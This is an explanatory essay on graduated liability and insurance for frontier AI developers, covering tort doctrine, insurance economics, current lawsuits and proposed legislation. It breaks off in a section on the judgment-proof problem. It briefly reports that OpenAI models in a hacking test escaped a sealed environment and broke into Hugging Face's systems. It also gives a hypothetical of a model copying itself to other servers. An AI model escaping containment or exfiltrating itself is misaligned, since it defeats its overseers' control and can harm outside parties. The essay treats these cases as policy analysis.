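# Liability and insurance for advanced AI developers, scaled to size and capability

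## What liability and insurance do, and how they could be graduated

Liability law determines who must pay when one party harms another. Liability insurance lets a party pay a fixed sum in advance so that an insurer covers damages it may later owe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make about 90 percent of all payments to the victims of civil wrongs. Both liability law and insurance already apply to companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Some scholars and campaigners want to graduate them, so that developers of larger or more dangerous systems face stricter rules, carry more insurance and pay more for it.

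Most of these proposals concern frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer is a business that uses or sells a developer's model in its own product or work.

### Tort law

A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Weil, a law professor, gives car accidents, medical malpractice, trespass and defective products as examples. If the victim sues and wins, the injurer pays damages.

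Under negligence, one of two standards for deciding whether an injurer owes anything, an injurer is liable only if it took less than reasonable care. For example, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and got a wrong answer. A British Columbia tribunal found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The tribunal awarded him CAD 650.88 in damages, or CAD 812.02 with interest and fees, as Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports. The airline would not have been negligent if it had taken reasonable care, even though the answer was wrong.

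Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it whether or not they were careful. A demolition company whose blast cracks a neighbour's wall must pay for the damage even if it took every precaution. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, according to Shavell (2005), *Liability for Accidents*. Courts generally also require the activity to be uncommon, a condition that Shavell (2018) rejects in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. This condition could matter a good deal for AI, which may be dangerous in some uses but is no longer uncommon.

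Damages can also be compensatory or punitive. Compensatory damages cover the victim's loss, such as repair bills, hospital costs and missed wages. Punitive damages are added to punish or deter. A driver who misjudges a corner and hits a parked car owes compensation, while one who hits it racing drunk may owe punitive damages as well. In the United States, Weil tells AXRP, punitive damages require the defendant to have acted with malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to compensation.

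### Why make injurers pay?

Liability compensates people who are harmed. Economists stress that it also gives firms a reason to prevent accidents, because they must pay for them. In Shavell's model, a firm spends an amount *x* on care, an accident happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises, and the accident does harm *h*. The social goal is to minimise the sum of spending on care and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. A firm with no liability bears only *x*, so it spends nothing on care.

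Suppose a firm's system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident. A precaution costing $1 million a year would cut the chance to 0.4%, and adding a second at the same cost would cut it to 0.1%.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Yearly chance of accident | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| One | $1 million | 0.4% | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |
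| Both | $2 million | 0.1% | $0.2 million | $2.2 million |

A firm that must pay for the harm it causes will spend $1 million on a precaution that cuts expected damages by $1.2 million, but not another $1 million on a further precaution that cuts them by only $0.6 million. A worked table in Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) shows the same pattern, in which moderate care is better than either no care or high care. On this account, liability is meant to prevent only the accidents that are worth preventing.

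Negligence can produce the same choice. If courts treat the first precaution as reasonable care, the firm can spend $1 million and owe nothing after an accident, or spend nothing and face $2 million in expected damages, so it takes the precaution. But while strict liability requires a court to know only how large the harm was, negligence also requires it to find out what the firm did, and what other precautions would have cost and achieved. Courts can't measure some kinds of care at all, so negligence gives people no reason to take more of it. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. A good deal of AI safety work may be like this, such as how long an engineer spends on a strange test result.

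The two rules also affect the amount of risky activity differently. The distinction between care and activity level goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which compared the two rules' incentives to reduce accident losses. Care is how safely someone does a thing, and activity level is how much of it they do. For a driver, care is speed and attention, and activity level is miles driven. For an AI developer, activity level might be how many models it trains and how widely it releases them.

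Suppose the imaginary firm could run a second, identical system that would earn it $1.5 million a year before safety costs and damages. Running it carefully would cost $1 million in precautions and still leave $0.8 million of expected harm to other people. The total of $1.8 million exceeds the earnings, so society is better off without the system. The careful firm would still run it under negligence, because it would pay only for the precautions, but not under strict liability, because it would expect to pay the full $1.8 million. Shavell shows that this excess activity under negligence grows with the expected harm that remains after reasonable care, which is a strong argument for strict liability where the remaining danger is large.

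One argument against strict liability is that victims can often take care too, but have less reason to if they expect full compensation. In Shavell's numerical example, plain strict liability leads only the injurer to take care, and total costs are 13; if both took care, they would be 11. The usual fix is a defence of contributory negligence, under which careless victims bear their own losses. This defence would naturally apply to a business that ignored a developer's warnings, but it has little relevance to people harmed by a power cut or an epidemic that they could have done nothing to prevent.

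All of this assumes that the injurer can pay. Some cannot, which makes them "judgment-proof" for damages beyond their means. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI, a chatbot company that faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, went bankrupt in October 2026.

### How insurance divides and prices a loss

An insurer agrees to cover a possible loss for a stated period in return for a payment called a premium. It rarely covers the whole loss. Suppose the imaginary firm buys insurance and then has its $200 million accident. The firm pays the first $10 million itself, which is called its retention. One insurer covers the part of the loss from $10 million to $60 million, and another covers the part from $60 million to $150 million. Each of these parts is called a layer. The most an insurer will pay under its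 policy is its limit, which here is $50 million for the first insurer and $90 million for the second. The firm also pays the last $50 million.

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, so that one bad year does not ruin them. Reinsurance works well for independent losses, such as separate warehouse fires in Ohio and Lyon, but badly for correlated losses, where one cause harms many policyholders at once.

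Insurance could easily undo the incentive to take precautions that liability creates. An insurer that covered the whole $200 million, with no layers, would have to charge at least the expected loss plus its expenses. The expected loss is $2 million a year for a firm without the precaution and $0.8 million for a firm with it. If the premium falls by $1.2 million when the firm adopts the precaution, the firm still gains by spending $1 million on it. A premium that depends on the policyholder's measured risk in this way is called risk-rated. If the insurer cannot tell whether the precaution is in place and charges the same either way, the firm saves $1 million by dropping it. This tendency to take less care when someone else will pay is called moral hazard. A retention reduces it because the firm bears some of the loss itself.

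Adverse selection is a separate problem that arises before a policy is signed. Suppose an insurer cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, so it charges each the average of their expected losses, $1.4 million a year. The careful firm declines because its cover is worth only $0.8 million. The insurer is left with the careless firm and loses an average of $0.6 million a year. It can raise its price or leave the market, but either way the careful firm cannot get cover at a fair price.

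Even a crude premium has some use, however. Trout (2026) suggests in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers who cannot judge an AI company's precautions could still charge by company size, scale of deployment and sector. Such a premium would not reward care, but it would rise with the company's activity, which negligence liability leaves mostly unchecked. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument follows from Shavell's distinction between care and activity.

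### Everyday and catastrophic harm

Known losses and claims involving AI already span about six orders of magnitude, from Air Canada's CAD 812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists the settlement in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), along with $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to fraudsters using AI-generated likenesses of its executives and a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. The Google figure is what the plaintiff demanded, which may be far from what a court would award.

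None of these was a catastrophe, including the largest. Anthropic's settlement resolved a great many copyright claims together, each of them modest. A catastrophe in the sense that matters here is a single acute event. Trout draws the line at $100 million and separates harms along a second dimension as well, according to whether the victims are the company's customers or outsiders. The AI examples are Trout's:

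| | Victims are customers | Victims are outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer follows a model's faulty advice and suffers minor harm | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted material |
| Large, rare and acute | An AI coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

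The last example was hypothetical in December 2025, but a non-catastrophic accident of the same kind happened in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, with their safeguards off, OpenAI models escaped a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports no substantial harm from this or from similar incidents that summer.

Even without lawsuits, a company has some reason to be careful, because customers harmed by its product can take their business elsewhere. Third parties have no business to withdraw. Trout concludes that liability and insurance can add the most for catastrophes that harm third parties, though this rests more on economic models than on measured results.

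"Everyday" describes how often a harm occurs and how far it spreads, not how grave it is, so everyday harms include deaths. In October 2026 the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Each has a named victim, an identifiable defendant and a claim of negligence, which courts handle routinely. A large company can pay such claims, and as they accumulate an insurer can learn what they usually cost.

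Neither advantage applies to catastrophes. Trout estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. In 2024, Weil put the largest insurance policies at around the same amount. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they weigh regulations, so a $10 billion policy would cover at most about 1,000 deaths.

Legislators have set the threshold for a catastrophe higher than Trout does. A California bill of 2025 set it at 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to News From The States. An Illinois bill of 2026 sets it at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A $400 million accident that killed or injured nobody would be a catastrophe by Trout's definition but not under either bill. Where the law treats catastrophes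 differently from other accidents, the threshold determines which rules apply.

### The three dials

A graduated system adjusts the liability standard, the amount of insurance a developer must hold, and the price of that insurance according to the developer's size and the capability of its models. A legislature can change any one of these without changing the others.

The liability standard can range from immunity through negligence to strict liability, and punitive damages can be added. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm only, so victims would not have to prove a defect. The Illinois bill, which OpenAI has backed, would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability when people use their models to cause catastrophic harm.

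Massachusetts made drivers carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire eventually did the same, according to CSIS. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a far larger hazard, nuclear reactors, by combining compulsory insurance with shared industry funds and a government backstop. A graduated rule for AI might require no insurance from a small start-up but a great deal from a company whose models could help someone attack a power grid.

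The price of cover is graduated when insurers charge riskier developers higher premiums. Insurers would normally set premiums, but a government can influence them, for example by requiring developers to disclose the information insurers need.

Changing only one part of a liability and insurance regime may achieve little. Strict liability has less effect on a company that could never pay the damages. Compulsory insurance at a flat price protects victims but can create moral hazard. A developer with immunity from lawsuits has no liability for an insurer to price.

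As of December 2026, no country or state appears to require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies four measures that recur in American and foreign frontier AI legislation: a safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Insurance is not among them. Illinois and New York now require outside audits, and Illinois also requires serious safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but CSIS describes no duty to insure in either state. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's, and Trout has proposed a mandate limited to catastrophic risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that House Democrats put forward draft legislation and Senate Democrats put forward a framework on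 the same day in October 2026. One plan would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the other would address catastrophic risks.

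## Who pays for harm done by AI under current and proposed law

In the United States, state tort law mostly decides who pays when an AI system hurts someone, and each of the 50 states has its own version. Software companies have no special exemption from it. Section 230, a federal statute, protects website owners from suits over what their users post, but it does not cover software in general, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out.

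Courts have applied tort law to general-purpose AI in only a few cases, so lawyers are still largely predicting how courts will apply it. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan gives one detailed prediction in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan as a reporter, or drafter, for an American Law Institute project on the subject. Judges often follow the institute's restatements, which summarize the law.

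### Negligence, step by step

The parents of a woman with epilepsy are suing OpenAI in a California court over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

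OpenAI very probably owed the woman a duty of care. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) says negligence law imposes a general duty to take reasonable care against foreseeable physical injury, and a bad medication schedule can foreseeably injure someone. A duty is harder to establish when the harm is financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan's examples are an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer and a chatbot that holds sexualised conversations with a child. Even if the developer was careless, neither victim would have a claim under existing negligence law, which recognises a duty to prevent purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

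The parents must next show a breach, meaning that OpenAI took less than reasonable care. Courts treat the violation of a safety statute or an industry standard as strong evidence of breach, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But nobody has settled how much testing a chatbot needs before it may discuss epilepsy drugs, or how often it may be wrong. Ramakrishnan distinguishes a medical chatbot that states plain falsehoods from one that offers a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. On that view, the parents' case would be fairly strong if any pharmacist would have seen the danger in the schedule, but weak if a competent neurologist might have suggested the same one.

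Ramakrishnan thinks some scholars exaggerate when they worry that courts cannot judge care at all if nobody understands how a model reaches its answers. A court can judge a carmaker by its policies, its release decisions and the fatality rates of its car models, and it can judge a careless driver without understanding how the driver's brain works.

Independent expert witnesses can be hard to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some probably still hold shares. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, its behaviour alone should be enough for the case to go to a jury. Courts already allow a similar inference of negligence from accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless.

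To prove causation, the parents must show that their daughter would have lived without the schedule and that OpenAI's carelessness was the reason she got it. If the carelessness was too little testing, they would have to show that more testing would have led OpenAI to fix the model or hold it back. Weil, who argues for strict liability, thinks many claims will fail on the second point, because nobody can trace the link between the carelessness and the output through the inside of a model.

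Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a sailor who had gone overboard and was last seen more than five hours before he was missed. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him, but the appeal court still awarded full damages. A plaintiff with damning internal emails from an AI company might get similar leniency, while one with only a transcript of the chat might not.

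Damage is the easiest element to prove in a case about a death, but it is an obstacle for diffuse harms, such as election interference, where no particular person has an injury to sue over. Very large harms can also be an obstacle, because judges sometimes limit a company's liability for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that these judges regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair.

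### When someone else misuses the model

Many of the catastrophes that worry AI companies involve a criminal. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company that releases a powerful model without checking how people could misuse it. Within months, someone uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The company will argue that the criminal's act was an intervening cause that broke the causal chain between its conduct and the harm.

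Most courts now accept that argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers will find this hard to claim, since they publish warnings about these dangers. But judges can reject such cases on other grounds. Some have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings for reasons of public policy, and courts have held that car dealers have no duty to check whether a customer has a driving licence. States disagree about guns, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that they may disagree about AI too. A developer could then be liable to an attack's victims in one state but not in another.

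Weil is more pessimistic about negligence. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a developer that does all the standard testing before releasing a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

The way a company releases a model also affects what victims can prove. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can log who used it and for what. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy in private, and victims of an attack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring proof of causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier method of release. Under negligence, a developer must weigh this advantage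 against the risk that a jury will find the release careless, but strict liability removes that risk because it doesn't depend on carelessness.

### Product liability

A plaintiff may also be able to sue over a defective product. According to LawAI, sellers are strictly liable for injuries from the foreseeable use of a product that is defective in its design, manufacture or accompanying information. An essay in Lawfare calls this one of the most promising routes for AI cases because the court can examine the product's defects without investigating the developer's often opaque practices.

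The developer will probably argue first that its model is a service, not a product. American courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida held, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot was a product, and a Missouri appeal court has said the same of the Lyft app. In litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California treated some features of the platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. The epilepsy suit is in California's state courts, so the state judge's ruling works against the parents, although it does not bind other trial judges.

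If ChatGPT is a product, the parents must still show a defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a cracked bottle, and does not fit a model that gives everyone the same service. They would have to claim a defective design or an inadequate warning. Courts have two main tests for design:

- Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This is a fairly strict standard, because it doesn't matter how careful the company was.
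- Under the risk-utility test, the question is whether the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits, which usually means asking whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost. This is very close to asking whether the company was negligent.

Product liability is therefore less strict than its reputation suggests, and its strictness varies by state. It also covers only products that a company has sold or distributed commercially. This excludes harm from stolen models, many free releases, and models that a company is still testing or using only internally. For instance, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still in testing and had not been sold, so product liability would not apply. Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability can supplement negligence but cannot replace it.

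### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger. Weil argues that courts should also apply it to people who create powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands.

This argument could not help the parents in the epilepsy case, since a chatbot's medical advice is far less dangerous than dynamite. It is meant for catastrophes, and even for those the precedents are discouraging. Courts consider how large the danger is, whether reasonable care can remove it, how valuable the activity is, and whether it is common. They rarely add to the list of activities they treat as abnormally dangerous. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought in 2024 that frontier development might conceivably qualify, because only a few firms did it. Under the American Law Institute's most recent restatement, however, an activity in common use can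 never qualify, and more companies are acquiring dangerous models each year. Courts have also generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, such as guns, and not to those who sell them.

A legislature could ignore these precedents and apply strict liability only to particular dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could define those capabilities clearly. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously seems to qualify, but the ability to find flaws in complex code is useful to both attackers and defenders. This objection is fair for hacking but weaker for pathogen design, which has fewer ordinary uses to protect.

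### The lawsuits so far

*Garcia*, the first major tort suit over a general-purpose chatbot, never reached a verdict. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The ruling that a chatbot is a product therefore rests only on one trial judge's refusal to dismiss the case. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, which makes further suits against it less worthwhile.

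Most of the litigation now concerns OpenAI. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. To prove breach, they allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat a Google release by one day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health. It also said that Raine already had a mental illness, which is relevant to causation.

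Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on one day in November 2025. In December a bank sued over a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was plotting against him. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits at 33 on December 1, 2026. One judge can decide questions that coordinated cases share, so a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect them all.

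Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with state attorneys general in August.

All of these suits concern everyday harm. They may establish how careful a developer must be with vulnerable users, but they will do little to clarify liability for computer worms or pathogens. Even the rules for everyday harm may take years to emerge, because most viable tort claims settle before judgment and a settlement creates no precedent.

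*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a victim can sue the company that supplied the software as well as the business that used it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, was rejected each time, and sued Workday for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join. The rulings rest on employment statutes rather than tort law and did not decide whether the software discriminated, but they show that a supplier cannot assume that only its customers will be sued.

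### How contracts move the loss to deployers

When a deployer buys access to a model, its contract with the developer governs what each owes the other. Software suppliers commonly cap their total liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have followed this pattern.

Suppose a chain of clinics pays a developer $60,000 a year for a model that answers patients' messages. The model gives dangerous advice, a patient is badly hurt, and a court orders the clinics to pay $3 million. Even if the fault lay entirely in the model, the clinics could recover at most $60,000 from the developer, or 2% of the loss. They or their insurer would have to pay the rest.

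The patient did not sign this contract, so the cap does not limit what the patient can claim from the developer directly. But suing the clinics is often easier. They had a duty to their patient, they chose to use the model, and their conduct is much simpler to explain to a jury than the training of a neural network. Air Canada was in the same position as the clinics when it had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's mistake.

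Making deployers pay makes some sense, since they decide what a model is used for and whether a human checks its work. But they can't retrain the model and usually can't inspect it. The caps on what they can recover from the developer also rise with their spending, not with the danger. A small water company that connects a cheap model to its pumps could cause a disaster and recover almost nothing from the developer. This seriously weakens efforts to make a developer's costs reflect the capability of its models.

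### The argument over strict liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in May 2024 that tort law should supplement regulation, though they would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Until Congress or the states regulate AI, the threat of lawsuits gives developers some reason to be careful. Tort law would still be useful afterwards because courts can respond to new facts case by case, many separate courts are harder for an industry to capture than one agency, and a company that meets the regulator's minimum can still be negligent.

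They did not think tort law was enough on its own, partly because the deterrent effect of liability depends on each company's own estimate of the danger, while a regulation applies whatever the company believes. The developers most willing to release their systems may be those that most underestimate the risk, and the prospect of damages does little to restrain a company that doesn't expect to owe any.

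Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should take priority over regulation. In his view, developers and their customers get most of the benefits of AI while other people bear much of the risk, and the direct remedy is to make developers pay for the harm. Regulators would have to work out which precautions are worth their cost while knowing less about the technology than the companies do, but a court applying strict liability would not have to weigh precautions against their cost.

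Weil's best argument for strict liability is that it rewards developers for inventing new precautions. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Under negligence, a developer that adopts the established methods is generally protected, so it has little to gain from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, every reduction in risk saves it money, including reductions that no court or regulator would have thought to demand. To guard against companies underestimating the danger, Weil would require more insurance for more capable models, so that a more cautious insurer also has to approve the risk. Some harms would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil would add punitive damages for accidents that come close to being catastrophes.

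Ramakrishnan's 2026 article defends the negligence standard on several grounds, mainly that AI companies do not collect all the benefits of their products. For example, a developer may have to decide how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask will benefit, but a few may use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer must pay for every such injury but gains almost nothing from each useful answer, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

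Both Shavell and Weil would deal with this by subsidising the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how a model responds to a particular question, since refusing would still cost less. To change that, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design one that does. For everyday harms, I find no good reply to this objection in Weil's published arguments. The objection is less persuasive for catastrophic harms, where a developer can often withhold a few dangerous capabilities and keep nearly all the benefits.

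Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether a court can find a developer negligent simply for releasing a model. Weil notes that when a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model. This is Shavell's distinction between care and activity level. Ramakrishnan replies that courts do sometimes call an activity itself negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company can be liable for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. But those cases mostly involve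 chatbots and vulnerable users, where the precautions are fairly well known, so they do not show how a court would treat a wholly new kind of failure.

Another argument for negligence concerns disasters that would bankrupt the developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a company with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The totals in the table follow from those figures if the company cares only about its expected costs and can lose no more than its assets.

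| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's expected loss under strict liability | Company's total | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

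Under strict liability, the company picks the basic programme, which is the worst of the three for society. The argument is correct that the company would upgrade if courts instead applied negligence and treated the advanced programme as reasonable care. It would then spend $50 million and owe nothing after a disaster, rather than face a total of $60 million for the basic programme.

If courts applying a negligence rule demanded the comprehensive programme, the company would compare $200 million with $60 million and go back to the basic one. This contradicts Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. Negligence improves on strict liability here only while the required care is cheap compared with what the company stands to lose, and neither rule is enough where proper care is expensive.

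The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that lawsuits cannot fund safety research that benefits every company, stop a race between developers, or do much to restrain governments. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence law cannot control the largest risks, and ends by calling for regulation that requires developers to investigate and reduce those risks before any harm occurs. They still disagree mainly about whether a developer that did everything reasonable should pay when a catastrophe happens anyway.

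### Europe

The European Union has moved towards strict liability for defective software. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove, for example by letting courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, a point on which American courts are divided. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or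 both. A company cannot use a contract to escape this liability to victims.

The parents in the epilepsy case would probably prefer this law to California's, because they would not have to argue about whether ChatGPT is a product and might not have to explain how it went wrong. But the directive would not cover some of the losses from a larger disaster. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to their property or data, but businesses cannot claim for lost income. A hospital that had to close after an AI-assisted cyberattack would have to rely on national tort law to recover the income it lost. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

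### Bills that would add or limit liability

American bills that explicitly make software developers liable have mostly faltered, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability principles. That would settle nationwide the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model, which is close to what Weil recommends.

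Narrower measures have done better. A California law bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI system acted autonomously. Another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Bills in Michigan and Florida would create similar rights for children, with punitive damages in Michigan and up to $10,000 per violation in Florida. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. If a company breaks its own framework, the breach would be useful evidence for plaintiffs, though these laws were not written to compensate victims.

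Other bills would reduce liability. Under SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, a developer would face ordinary liability for small harms and less for the largest, which is the reverse of a graduated system. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare such broad shields to Section 230, which helped the internet grow but may have made it harder to govern social media properly. They think a similarly unconditional shield for frontier AI would be unwise.

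A conditional shield, or safe harbour, protects only developers that meet certain requirements. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes one version, in which companies get immunity in return for outside audits and public disclosure. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would help a developer defend itself against personal injury claims.

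The case for such verifiers starts from a defect in liability law, which can give developers a good reason not to investigate dangers. Investigating a danger creates evidence that the developer knew about it, and that evidence can later persuade a jury to award punitive damages. If an outside examination brings legal protection, the developer has a reason to open its files. Specialist verifiers could also revise their standards faster than a legislature can.

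But developers would presumably choose and pay their verifiers, as banks did with the credit rating agencies that gave top marks to mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. A verifier that refuses too many certificates would lose customers to one that refuses fewer. A state could revoke the licences of lax verifiers, but for catastrophic risks it might not discover the laxity until after a catastrophe. AI evaluation already has a milder form of this problem. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of frontier companies founded many of the leading independent testing groups, which depend on those same companies for voluntary access to their models.

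Even an honest verifier could slow progress. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that once companies can get immunity by following a fixed set of practices, they have less reason to do more, which is a problem in a field where nobody yet knows the best practices. A safe harbour that treated certification as only some evidence of reasonable care would do less damage than full immunity, because a jury could still find the certified precautions inadequate.

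Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider the opposite approach, in which a developer that hired no independent investigators would pay extra damages if it later lost a lawsuit over the kind of harm they might have found. After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors would be personally liable as well. Developers would still have a reason to hire investigators, and an auditor's approval of a model would not take away a victim's right to compensation.

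## Making developers pay for risks larger than their assets

A company can lose only what it owns, however much harm it does. Suppose the firm in the earlier example has only $50 million to lose, and its system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million accident. The firm expects to pay $0.5 million a year in damages without the first precaution and $0.2 million with it. The precaution costs $1 million and prevents $1.2 million of expected harm, but it saves the firm only $0.3 million, so the firm goes without it. This is called the judgment-proof problem. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least about $167 million to lose.

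A negligence rule would not help, because the firm would still rather risk $0.5 million than spend $1 million. Limited assets also distort the choice between precautions. A firm with $50 million gains nothing by halving the damage from a $200 million accident, because it would go bankrupt either way. It has some reason to make such accidents rarer but none to limit their damage.

### Are frontier developers judgment-proof?

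For everyday harms, the largest developers are not, although smaller ones such as Character.AI can run out of money.

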